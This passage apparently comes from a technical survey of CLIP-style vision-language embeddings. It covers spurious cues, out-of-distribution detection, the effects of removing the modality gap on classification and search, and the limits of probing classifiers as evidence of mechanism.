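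Later benchmark papers still attribute the whole drop to reliance on the background, as *SwordBench* (2026) does in its description of the dataset. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) instead uses the photographs to train new classifiers on pairs of similar animals. In training, for example, one animal always appears on snow and the other always on grass. The test set contains the reversed pairings, a direct contradict condition, and some held-out photographs with the original pairing. The two need separate scores because an average over both would hide part of the effect.

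*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) comes closer to holding content fixed. It pairs every background with all 33 object classes, so no background is unique to one class.

A model that relies on snow doesn't necessarily rely on compression, because background is visible and often part of what a picture shows. The method for testing reliance on background can still be applied to other cues. It is even easier to use with file processing, as in Stojnić and colleagues' experiments with JPEG settings, and PairCams is a version of it for cameras. Dataset of origin is harder to test, because one has to vary subject, camera and processing separately.

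### When the training data already contain the exception

A contradict condition is a weaker test if the training data contain many examples of the exception. A model trained on thousands of photographs of polar bears on grass may recognise them there and still rely on the background for other animals. The latest iNaturalist photographs are less likely to appear in older training sets, but those sets can still contain similar scenes.

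*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which Fang and colleagues trained CLIP on ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet pictures with their original web text. The resulting models lacked the robustness to ImageNet's shifted variants that web-trained CLIP models have. The contrastive loss and captions therefore can't be enough to produce this robustness, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the quality and diversity of the training data.

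Researchers often measure "effective robustness", which is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary data would predict. The result also depends on which data they treat as ordinary. Crabbé and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues (2023) found no model stood out when they used YFCC-15M alongside ImageNet as the ordinary data. CLIP's advantage therefore comes partly from treating ImageNet as ordinary data for a model that wasn't trained on it specifically.

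Close matches to the test images in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's accuracy. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without these matches, the largest relative losses were 11.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6.0% on ImageNet-R. A relative loss of 11.1% would lower an accuracy of 50% to about 44%.

The pruned data still contained many other drawings, so this result doesn't show how CLIP would perform on a style it had never seen. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tests this by training CLIP models on ordinary LAION data and on LAION-N, a subset restricted to natural images. It compares the models on cleaned test sets of natural images and of renditions. A difference in performance on the renditions can show the benefit of having seen the style in training, even if no training image resembles a particular test image.

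Overlap with the training data matters less when each photograph is tested in two versions, saved in different ways. A model that has seen a similar wolf before has much the same advantage on both versions, so comparing them is still useful.

Crabbé and colleagues also looked for a sign of robustness in the embeddings. Most of the robust CLIP models had a few coordinates far larger than the rest, and none of the non-robust ones did. But fine-tuning on ImageNet removed these outliers while much of the robustness remained, so the absence of these outliers is not evidence that a model will fail, and its predictions still need to be tested.

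### Finding cues nobody suspected

All these tests require someone to name the cue first. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, search for candidates by measuring which parts of an embedding contribute to a prediction. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image representations, just before the final projection, and estimate how much the image-text similarity $y$ would fall if component $j$ were zero:

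$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the component's activation. For example, if a component has an activation of 3 and the similarity rises by 0.01 per unit of activation, its contribution is about 0.03.

They then compare this contribution with its usual value for the class. Suppose a component contributes 0.005 on average to the "crane" score of real cranes, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A contribution of 0.03 is 5 standard deviations above average, so the method flags it, as it does anything more than 3 standard deviations above. A person then looks at the pictures that activate the component most and works out what they have in common.

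This procedure found more than 220 failures across several CLIP models. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine), and others from compound nouns, printed text or spurious visual cues. Classifiers based on class names were less affected by spurious cues than linear classifiers trained on image embeddings, but worse at handling ambiguous words and printed text.

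Dreyer and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a medical CLIP model to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Their method flagged a component that represented reddish backgrounds and counted towards "not melanoma". They checked this by adding red to the test images.

| Lesions | Original images (%) | Red added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| melanoma | 80.5 | 59.9 |
| not melanoma | 68.1 | 82.8 |

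Adding red makes the classifier less likely to predict melanoma, so its accuracy falls on melanomas and rises on other lesions. If one lesion in five were a melanoma, adding red would raise overall accuracy from 70.6% to 78.2% even though the classifier would miss twice as many melanomas. When the researchers retrained the classifier with random variation along the red direction, adding red lowered melanoma accuracy by only 5.1 points.

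The attribution only suggested that the classifier used the cue, and changing the colour confirmed it. An invisible trace, such as a JPEG setting, would be harder to find this way because the pictures that most activate a component responding to it might have nothing visible in common. Most components in the study had visually dissimilar top pictures. Comparing each component's activations with file metadata, or with settings the researchers assigned themselves, could reveal traces that visual inspection would miss.

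### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In this literature, out-of-distribution detection commonly means deciding whether an image belongs to a class outside a known list. It doesn't test for shortcuts. A polar bear on grass belongs to a known class, so a good detector should accept it, even if the classifier misclassifies it because of the grass. A detector can also correctly reject an unknown animal without revealing which cues the classifier uses for the known ones.

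CLIP-based detectors often use the embeddings of class names as prototypes, or typical examples. MCM, a common method, applies a softmax to an image's similarities with the known class names and uses the highest probability as its score. Suppose the known classes are "cat" and "dog" and the temperature is 0.01. An image of a lynx with similarities of 0.26 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog" scores 0.998, while an image of a half-hidden cat with similarities of 0.24 and 0.23 scores 0.73. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector accepts the lynx, which belongs to neither class, and rejects the cat.

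Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, attribute such errors partly to the modality gap. They argue that an unknown image may be close to a class name because of where images and texts lie in the embedding space, even if the two aren't similar in meaning. To reduce these errors, they average the embeddings of each class's labelled training images to get an image prototype. They then compute one MCM score with the image prototypes and another with the class names, and take the mean.

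The usual measure is FPR95, the share of unknown images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known list, the combined score lowered FPR95 from 32.6% to 24.2%. Labelled photographs could improve the prototypes even in a model without a modality gap, so the experiment shows that class names are imperfect prototypes but not that the gap is the cause.

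A constant gap can't cause these errors in MCM because it cancels in the softmax. The gap would matter if a detector put image and text prototypes into the same softmax. The shared coordinates used earlier, 0.4 for images and −0.4 for texts, would give every image prototype an advantage of 0.32 over the text prototypes, enough to make the class names irrelevant at a temperature of 0.01. Wang, Riddell and colleagues avoid this by computing the two scores separately.

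Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, use "modality gap" for something else, the distance between a class name's embedding and the best possible image prototype. They prove that the best prototype is a weighted sum of image embeddings. If a class name's embedding $r$ has a part outside the space that such sums can reach, its squared distance from the best prototype $w^*$ is at least

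$$\|r-w^*\|^2 \ge 2\,(1-\|r_S\|)$$

where $r_S$ is the part of $r$ inside that space. If $r_S$ has length 0.8, the squared distance is at least 0.4.

This result is weaker evidence against using class names as prototypes than it seems. The part of $r$ outside the space is perpendicular to every image embedding used to define the space, so it adds nothing to their similarities with $r$. It affects them only indirectly, by leaving less of the vector's length for the part inside the space, and this effect may be larger for some classes than for others. The bound also falls to zero if the image embeddings span all 512 dimensions, which requires only 512 linearly independent embeddings. Class names can still be poor prototypes in that case, but for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

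Hu and colleagues build on NegLabel, which adds 10,000 words unrelated to the known classes and measures how much of the softmax probability goes to the known classes. Their method starts with text prototypes and updates them during testing, using CLIP's predictions on the unlabelled test images.

| Method | FPR95, ImageNet-1k as the known classes (%) |
|---|---|
| MCM | 43.9 |
| NegLabel | 25.4 |
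| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 18.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | 12.8 |

AdaNeg also learns from the test images but keeps the class names as anchors, and it achieves about half of the new method's improvement over NegLabel. The rest could come from better image prototypes or better learning from the test stream. The new method also performs poorly when the unknown classes resemble the known ones, accepting 52.9% of the unknown images on a separate benchmark of such classes.

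Learning from test images can also introduce a shortcut. The known images in this benchmark come from ImageNet and the unknown ones from other collections, which may differ in file processing as well as subject. Prototypes built from these images could therefore separate the collections partly by traces of that processing. To test for this, one could save the known and unknown images with the same file settings, then with different settings, and then with those settings swapped. If the detector relies on the traces, its error rate will change even though the content of the images does not.

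## Removing the modality direction and measuring the effect

To test whether answers depend on modality, researchers change the embeddings, because turning a photograph into a caption would change its content, whereas re-saving it with another compression setting would not. They estimate the modality direction, remove it and run the same classification or search again. Accuracy has risen, fallen or stayed the same, depending on the paper. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "closing the gap" for several different operations, and because the same operation can help one readout and harm another.

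### Four operations

Let $v$ be a unit vector along the modality direction, so that an embedding $z$ has coordinate $\beta_z = z\cdot v$ on that axis. Let $\bar\beta_m$ be the average coordinate of modality $m$ and $\mu_m$ its centroid. Sharma and Saxena distinguish four operations.

| Operation | Result | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| offset subtraction | $z-\bar\beta_m v$ | the modality's average position on the axis |
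| projection | $z-\beta_z v$ | each embedding's own coordinate on the axis |
| projection with rescaling | $(z-\beta_z v)/\sqrt{1-\beta_z^2}$ | the same coordinate, and the differences in length that projection leaves |
| centring | $(z-\mu_m)/\|z-\mu_m\|$ | the modality's whole mean, on and off the axis, and the differences in length |

Suppose images average 0.40 on the axis and one image has a coordinate of 0.43. Offset subtraction leaves that image at 0.03, so it still differs from other images along the axis. Projection puts every image at 0. It also shortens this image's vector to 0.90, and rescaling then stretches it back to 1, with larger original coordinates leading to more stretching.

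The centroid distance can't distinguish the first two operations. In Sharma and Saxena's tests, offset subtraction left an average distance of 0.05821 and projection left 0.05817, because both bring the two centroids to the same position along $v$.

### What the direction adds to a score

Write an image's coordinate as $\beta_x=\bar\beta_{\text{img}}+r_x$ and a text's as $\beta_t=\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}+r_t$, where $r$ is the deviation from the modality's average. If $x_\perp$ and $t_\perp$ are the parts of the vectors off the axis, their similarity is

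$$x\cdot t = x_\perp\cdot t_\perp+\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}+\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\,r_t+\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}\,r_x+r_x r_t$$

The earlier argument that a shared coordinate cancels relied on both deviations being zero. In real embeddings they are small but not zero. Which terms affect the ranking then depends on the candidates. When one image is compared with many texts, the second and fourth terms are the same for every text and can't affect the ranking, but the third and fifth can. In a mixed index, the candidates also differ in modality, so even the averages affect the ranking.

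In September 2026, Sharma and Saxena reported how all four operations changed three readouts of CLIP and SigLIP. Mean recall is the average of three percentages: the share of queries with a correct result in the top one, the top five and the top ten. NDCG@10 is higher when relevant results rank nearer the top of the first ten. If only one item is relevant, NDCG@10 is 1 when that item ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, 0.29 when it ranks tenth and 0 when it ranks lower.

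| Operation | Classification accuracy (points) | Image-text retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed search (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| offset subtraction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| projection | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| projection with rescaling | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| centring | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The figures are averages over 15 encoder-dataset combinations for classification and 16 configurations for each kind of search. All four operations improved mixed search and worsened ordinary retrieval.

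### Classification: a bias towards some classes

For classification, Sharma and Saxena subtracted the offset from the image only. The new score for a class with text embedding $t$ is

$$(x-\bar\beta_{\text{img}}v)\cdot t = x\cdot t-\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\,\beta_t$$

so each class receives its own fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the picture shows. Take a mean image coordinate of 0.4 and two classes that score 0.25 and 0.24, with coordinates of −0.46 and −0.50. The first class gains 0.184 and ends at 0.434. The second gains 0.200 and ends at 0.440, so the prediction flips. The classes furthest from the images along the axis gain the most.

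Subtracting an offset from the class-name embeddings instead would not have changed the predictions, because it would subtract the same $\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}\beta_x$ from every class's score. A paper that reports "subtracting the gap" without saying whether it subtracted from the image or text embeddings therefore omits a detail that determines the result.

Offset subtraction lowered accuracy by only 2.06 points, from 60.71% to 58.65%, but it changed 27.07% of all predictions. It changed 7.82% of predictions from right to wrong, 5.76% from wrong to right, and 13.49% from one wrong answer to another.

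Sharma and Saxena also checked which terms of the decomposition reproduce these changes. The off-axis similarity plus $\bar\beta_{\text{img}}r_t$ reproduced 93.8% of them, and adding $r_x r_t$ raised this above 99.99%. The two omitted terms are equal for every class, so the other three had to reproduce the decision, and the second figure isn't evidence for the theory. The 93.8% shows that the deviation of the individual image rarely matters.

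*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* derives the same kind of bias for a symmetric correction, which moves images and texts towards each other along the full difference $g$ between their centroids. A class with text embedding $t_c$ gains in proportion to $-g\cdot t_c$. Across ten datasets, with the correction strong enough to make the centroids meet, this quantity had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with how often the model predicted a class and 0.78 with how many previously correct predictions switched to that class. Predictions became concentrated on a few favoured classes. A moderate correction often spread them more evenly and improved accuracy, so the bias isn't always harmful.

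#### Why centring can help where offset subtraction hurts

Centring also adds a class bias, but a different one. For a fixed image, the dot product of the centred vectors is

$$(x-\mu_{\text{img}})\cdot(t-\mu_{\text{txt}})=x\cdot t-\mu_{\text{img}}\cdot t+\text{constant}$$

before the division by length. Each class loses its similarity to the average image, so a class name that scores well with every picture gets marked down. Offset subtraction removes only the part of $\mu_{\text{img}}\cdot t$ that lies along $v$. That part alone needn't resemble the whole, which may be why one operation lost accuracy and the other gained it.

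This correction makes sense if the classes are about equally common. Sharma and Saxena estimated the means on one half of each dataset and tested on the other, with the same class proportions in both. In a photo library that is 90% dogs, the average image looks like a dog, so centring would penalise the class "dog".

Liu and colleagues found that centring lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 from 62.62% to 60.23%. The methods they compared against used the same training data as their own method, 3.3 million web pairs, so the means may have come from those pairs instead of from ImageNet photographs and class names. If so, they subtracted the wrong means for ImageNet. Testing both sets of means on one model would show whether that explains the drop.

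### Retrieval: a distortion of scale

If the same two texts are captions competing for an image with a coordinate of exactly 0.4, projecting both sides gives the same scores as before, 0.434 and 0.440. Rescaling then divides each score by the remaining lengths of the image and that caption, which are 0.917 for the image and 0.888 and 0.866 for the two captions.

| Score | Caption at −0.46 | Caption at −0.50 | Winner |
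|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.250 | 0.240 | first |
| after projection | 0.434 | 0.440 | second |
| after projection with rescaling | 0.533 | 0.554 | second |
| with a length correction | 0.388 | 0.378 | first |

Projection already put the wrong caption ahead, and rescaling widened its lead from 0.006 to 0.021. Sharma and Saxena's averages follow a similar pattern. Projection alone lowered mean recall by 0.071, and projection with rescaling lowered it by 0.143, so rescaling accounts for about half the loss and deleting the coordinate accounts for the rest.

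The length correction in the last row multiplies the rescaled score by the caption's remaining length to the power $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=1$ undoes the rescaling of the captions. Sharma and Saxena derive a larger value from the geometry,

$$\gamma = 1+\frac{|\bar\beta_{\text{img}}|}{|\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}|\,\bar s}$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity of matching pairs after projection and rescaling. With average coordinates of 0.4 and −0.48 and $\bar s=0.5$, $\gamma$ is 2.67. The part above 1 approximates the term $\beta_x\beta_t$ that the projection deleted, because a caption far out on the axis has both a short remaining length and a low original score.

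This correction raised mean recall from 0.7073 to 0.8441, recovering 95.4% of the loss. But the untouched embeddings scored 0.8506, so leaving the direction in place is better for ordinary image-text retrieval. Using a single constant exponent for all configurations gave nearly the same recall as the formula, 0.8407. The formula's prediction was closer than the constant to the best exponent in 12 of 16 configurations. These results make the formula more useful as evidence for the explanation than as a practical tool.

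Centring did much less harm in these tests, but Liu and colleagues again reported a worse result. The share of COCO images whose top result was a correct caption fell from 53.42% to 43.74%, while the score for text-to-image search fell by less than a percentage point.

Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *TowerBridge*, offer another reason not to delete the direction. They identified two leading directions in CLIP models, which line up with the gap and with the mean that images and texts share. Removing both directions made retrieval worse on every CLIP model they tested, but shrinking them by 10% improved it on every one. They conclude that these directions carry useful content as well as misleading agreement.

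One method chooses which directions to shrink by comparing matching pairs with hard negatives, the highest-scoring wrong candidates. Along some directions, the hard negatives agree more than the matching pairs do. Choosing a quarter of all directions this way and shrinking them by 10% raised the sum of six recall percentages by 12.5 points on COCO's validation data. Shrinking the same number of leading principal components, chosen without knowing which pairs match, raised the sum by at most 0.3 points. The size of the modality gap hardly changed.

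Their full method raised total recall on COCO's test set by 16.8 points, or 2.8 points per recall measure, averaged over 21 CLIP models. On Flickr30k, it raised total recall by 6.6 points. The 25,000 labelled pairs used for the edits came from COCO, so part of the larger gain is probably specific to that dataset.

### Mixed search: sorting by modality

In a mixed index, the shared coordinates favour all candidates of the query's own modality. If the average coordinate is 0.4 for images and −0.48 for texts, then for a typical image query, the axis adds 0.16 to the similarity score of a typical image and subtracts 0.19 from that of a typical text. This gap of 0.35 is often much larger than the score differences due to content.

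Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, isolated the effect by replacing text documents with screenshots of the same text. A search engine that ignored modality would perform equally well however many documents they replaced. CLIP's NDCG@10 for text queries was 0.22 with only text documents, fell to 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, and rose to 0.36 when all were. In a collection of 5,000 documents, the 1% still in text form is 50 documents, enough to fill the top ten results. Once those are replaced too, the screenshots are ranked only against each other.

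As a check, Li and colleagues gave every screenshot a score of zero, which put them all at the bottom of the ranking. This produced nearly the same curve. The experiment is convincing because it changes the documents' modality but not their words.

To fix this, they centre queries, text documents and images separately, each with its own mean. Queries need their own mean because they are shorter than documents, and CLIP places short and long texts differently. They tested the method on MixBench, a benchmark they built with equal numbers of image-only, text-only and combined documents. The table gives NDCG@10 for two of the five models they centred. The last row shows VLM2Vec for comparison, a larger vision-language model that other researchers adapted to produce embeddings.

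| Model | Google WIT | COCO | OVEN | VisualNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.505 | 0.426 | 0.389 | 0.596 |
| the same, centred | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
| SigLIP | 0.546 | 0.327 | 0.372 | 0.385 |
| the same, centred | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.532 | 0.769 |
| VLM2Vec (Qwen version) | 0.632 | 0.753 | 0.412 | 0.734 |

Centring beat VLM2Vec on every dataset except COCO, which was part of VLM2Vec's training data, and Li and colleagues report that it took a seventy-fifth of the computation. Centring also made it easier to combine an image and its text in one document, which they represent by a weighted average of the two embeddings. Before centring, the average typically did no better than the image or the text alone, but afterwards a mixture did best.

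The means came from the training portions of several datasets, including all four in MixBench, and the very short queries in OVEN needed a separate mean. The means for a new archive, such as one of engineering drawings and maintenance reports, should therefore be estimated from that archive. Li and colleagues also justify the method by assuming that an image and its text differ by a constant vector. This assumption is too strong, because matching pairs still differed substantially after centring in Liu and colleagues' measurements.

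#### Controls with other directions

Removing any direction changes the scores a little, so Sharma and Saxena compared the modality direction with others in 48 mixed-search settings.

| What they removed | NDCG@10 | Agreement with the original order within a modality |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0002 | 1.000 |
| modality direction | 0.2160 | 0.896 |
| second principal component | 0.0013 | 0.872 |
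| random direction | 0.0002 | 1.000 |
| both means in full (centring) | 0.2417 | 0.796 |

The random direction is a weak control because it carries almost none of the variation, so removing it hardly changes anything. The second principal component is a much better control. Removing it disturbed the order within each modality slightly more than removing the modality direction did, yet search performance across modalities stayed close to zero. The improvement therefore comes from removing modality, not from disturbing the ranking in general.

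The baseline of 0.0002 is not as bad as it looks, because these tests count only the paired item of the other modality as relevant. If the query is a photograph, another photograph of the same scene counts as a wrong answer. On the COCO part of MixBench, where a text query can have relevant documents of any kind, the same researchers measured 0.4543 before any change, 0.6612 after removing the modality direction and 0.6892 with centring.

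The control isolated the modality direction's effect less clearly in classification. Putting the second component back in place of the modality direction, with matched coefficients, still reproduced 62.6% of the change in scores.

Sharma and Saxena then predicted the effects for a model they had not used before, an open CLIP with a ConvNeXt image encoder, before looking at its results. They predicted the correct sign for 10 of the 12 effects of four operations on three tasks. But only one of their seven predicted ranges contained the measured value, and they ranked the operations correctly for only one task. The theory can suggest which operation to try on a new model, but one still has to measure the size of the effect.

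The problem also occurs outside plain CLIP search. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) tested three retrieval models on slides stored as text, images, or both. All three models gave different scores to equally relevant versions of a document, and irrelevant text disrupted the ranking.

### Stability under noise

The stability gain that Chowers and colleagues report depends on removing the gap in a way designed to preserve the answers given without any disturbance.

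They start with the difference between the centroids and take out every part of it that lies in a direction along which the texts vary:

$$g' = g - VV^{\top}g$$

where the columns of $V$ are the principal components of the texts. All texts then have the same coordinate along $g'$. Moving the texts by any multiple of $g'$ changes their squared distances from a given image by one common amount, so the nearest text stays the nearest. Rescaling afterwards doesn't upset this, because the moved texts all have the same length.

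Their robustness theorem concerns noise in the text embeddings. An image $y$ has a nearest text $t_1$ and a competitor $t_2$, and $d$ is the distance from the image to the midpoint between them. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate tilts the boundary between the two texts. If the noise doesn't move their midpoint, it adds an error with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma d$ to the comparison. The lead of $t_1$ over $t_2$ depends only on directions in which the texts differ, so moving both texts toward the image along $g'$ shrinks $d$ without changing the lead.

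For a lead of 0.01, with $\sigma=0.005$ and $d=1.2$, the error has a standard deviation of 0.0085 and the answer flips about 12% of the time. Closing a gap of 0.79 reduces $d$ to 0.9 and the flip rate to about 6%.

The benefit also depends on how texts are ranked. Chowers and colleagues rank them by distance. With a plain dot product and no rescaling, moving every text by the same vector would add the same constant to every score and leave the effect of the noise unchanged.

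#### Artificial noise, rounding and rephrasing

They first added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings of several models and repeated this 100 times for each gap size. Closing the gap made the answers more stable in ImageNet-style classification and in multiple-choice questions about images, and widening it made them less stable. Accuracy without noise stayed the same, as the theorem predicts.

The exact method works only if there is some direction in which the texts don't vary. The 1,000 class names of ImageNet can vary in all 512 dimensions of a small CLIP model, and then $g'$ is zero. Chowers and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate version, which ignores text directions with little variance. On ImageNet and COCO, it lowered accuracy by less than 1% at a moderate setting and raised robustness by up to about 10%.

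A more practical source of noise is quantisation, which rounds the numbers in stored embeddings to save space. They divided the range from −3 to 3 into equal intervals and found that closing the gap before rounding made CLIP's answers more stable. That range is very wide for vectors of length 1. With 256 intervals, each step is 0.023, about half the size of a typical coordinate in 512 dimensions (about 0.044). Fitting the range to the data would be a useful comparison, because it would remove much of the rounding error without changing the gap.

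The last test changed the wording. Replacing one prompt template with another can lower such models' accuracy by more than 6%. For the multiple-choice questions, Chowers and colleagues replaced the correct answer with another accepted answer and drew three new wrong ones, repeating this 500 times. As they closed the modality gap, accuracy on the changed answers rose considerably and accuracy on the original answers stayed the same.

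Their theorem doesn't cover this result, as they point out. Rephrasing shifts the texts together, mostly within the directions in which texts already vary, and produces little or no variation along the gap. So the gain is puzzling, because moving all texts along $g'$ can change a choice between two answers only if the answers differ along $g'$. The improvement must come from whatever small differences remain there, and measuring them would show whether this explanation holds.

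#### Why the accuracy results differ

Sharma and Saxena changed more than a quarter of the predictions by subtracting the gap, while Chowers and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. Both can be right because Sharma and Saxena moved the image along an axis on which the class names have different coordinates, and Chowers and colleagues moved the texts along an axis on which all the texts have the same coordinate.

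In the example with the two classes, suppose both had a coordinate of −0.48. Subtracting the image offset would add 0.192 to each score, giving 0.442 and 0.432, and the first class would still win. With the actual coordinates of −0.46 and −0.50, the first class loses, because the 0.04 difference in coordinates adds 0.016 more to the second class's score than to the first's, and the first class led by only 0.01. Subtracting a gap that is nearly perpendicular to the texts can therefore still change which class wins when the lead is this small.

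Chowers and colleagues' theorem and experiments also don't involve a mixed index, where moving only the texts would change how they rank against the images.

### Medical images and records

The contents of medical collections closely resemble each other. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured the length of the mean embedding, which is close to 1 when all embeddings point the same way. The length was 0.986 for CLIP's embeddings of retinal photographs in BRSET and 0.691 for its embeddings of everyday photographs in COCO-QA. For unit vectors, these lengths imply total variances of 0.03 and 0.52.

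They moved the image and text embeddings towards each other by an adjustable fraction of the gap, rescaled them and joined each image embedding to its text embedding. A linear classifier then predicted a diagnosis from the pair. They used four medical datasets, one of chest X-rays, one of skin lesions and two of retinal photographs, and compared them with four non-medical datasets. They tested CLIP, SigLIP and two medical models.

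Closing part of the gap consistently improved the classifier's AUC. Closing all of it was sometimes slightly worse than stopping earlier, particularly for the medical models on the retinal photographs. Restrepo and colleagues attribute the decline near full closure to a loss of information specific to each modality. General models gained more on medical data than the medical models did.

The gains may have little to do with modality. This classifier gives images and texts separate weights and never compares them, and its constant term can offset any fixed shift. Without rescaling, the best possible classifier would therefore perform equally well at every gap size. But moving the vectors towards the other modality shortens them, and rescaling them to length 1 then enlarges the small differences between patients. This could help a classifier that trains in small steps and stops early. Standardising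 every coordinate before training would test this. If a smaller gap then gave no advantage, the scale of the features would be the cause of the gains.

*Closing the gap in multimodal medical representation alignment* (2026) changes the training loss instead. On ROCO, a collection of radiology images with text, it compares ordinary CLIP training at a fixed temperature of 0.07 to training with a new loss meant to close the gap, and tests both on retrieval and captioning. Since training can alter everything else in the embeddings along with the gap, the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing one direction from a finished model.

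## What embeddings can and cannot show about mechanism

People often skip tests like those in the last two sections and infer how a model works from the shape of its embeddings. The argument usually goes like this:

1. A classifier can read a signal, such as the type of camera, from the embeddings.
2. The signal accounts for much of the variation among them.
3. So the model relies on the signal.
4. So the signal explains the model's errors.

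Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, while steps 3 and 4 are claims about how the model produces its answers. Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim made a similar leap from measurement to mechanism when they took CLOOB's near-perfect separability on COCO as a sign of what the model focuses on. Much of the evidence about such leaps comes from work on language models, where researchers have used probes heavily and criticised them in detail.

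### What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe's high accuracy may come from what the probe learned as well as from the embeddings. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a language model. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by recognising each word and memorising its label.

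To measure this, they built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, so "dog" might always be labeled a preposition. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
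|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control, so the small gain on the real task may come from memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

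For image embeddings, the random labels have to belong to something that recurs in the training and test data, such as the photographer. If each photograph had its own random label, no probe could predict the label of a new photograph. If a probe can predict a "camera" randomly assigned to each photographer, it is recognising photographers. Splitting the data by photographer, as Ramos and colleagues did, prevents this.

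*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a language model's chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. In the main analysis, all 50 real probes beat these controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. The equivalent for cameras would be to shuffle the labels among each photographer's own pictures, which requires photographers who used more than one camera.

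Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. A control task gives "love" only one label, whereas in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov propose instead measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings, which counts the probe's complexity as well as its mistakes.

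*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random labelling. A representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes any assignment of labels to words easier to learn.

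A highly selective probe for camera labels could still rely on the picture's content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, therefore goes too far for these labels when it says high selectivity shows that a representation genuinely encodes the probed property.

An untrained network is another baseline. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built networks to compute known features of their inputs. A linear probe could read the simplest feature with at least 98% accuracy before any training. If a probe can read a compression setting as well from an encoder with random weights as from the trained one, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that training made the encoder represent compression.

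### Encoded but not used

Even a well-controlled probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, because researchers train the probe after the model. Belinkov (2021) makes this point in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, and describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues. In that experiment, a property was the same for every training example and therefore useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the resulting model.

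Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from its vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors of BERT, a language model, and projected out the directions the classifier used. They repeated this on the resulting vectors until no classifier beat guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer, which was about 94% accurate with the original vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

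| Property deleted | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion (%) | Most common label (%) | Word accuracy, random directions deleted (%) | Word accuracy, property deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
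| start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| end of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but deleting the boundary information did not hurt BERT's performance. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt performance far more than deleting random directions did. BERT's last layer therefore seems to use parts of speech but not phrase boundaries, although earlier layers may already have used the boundaries.

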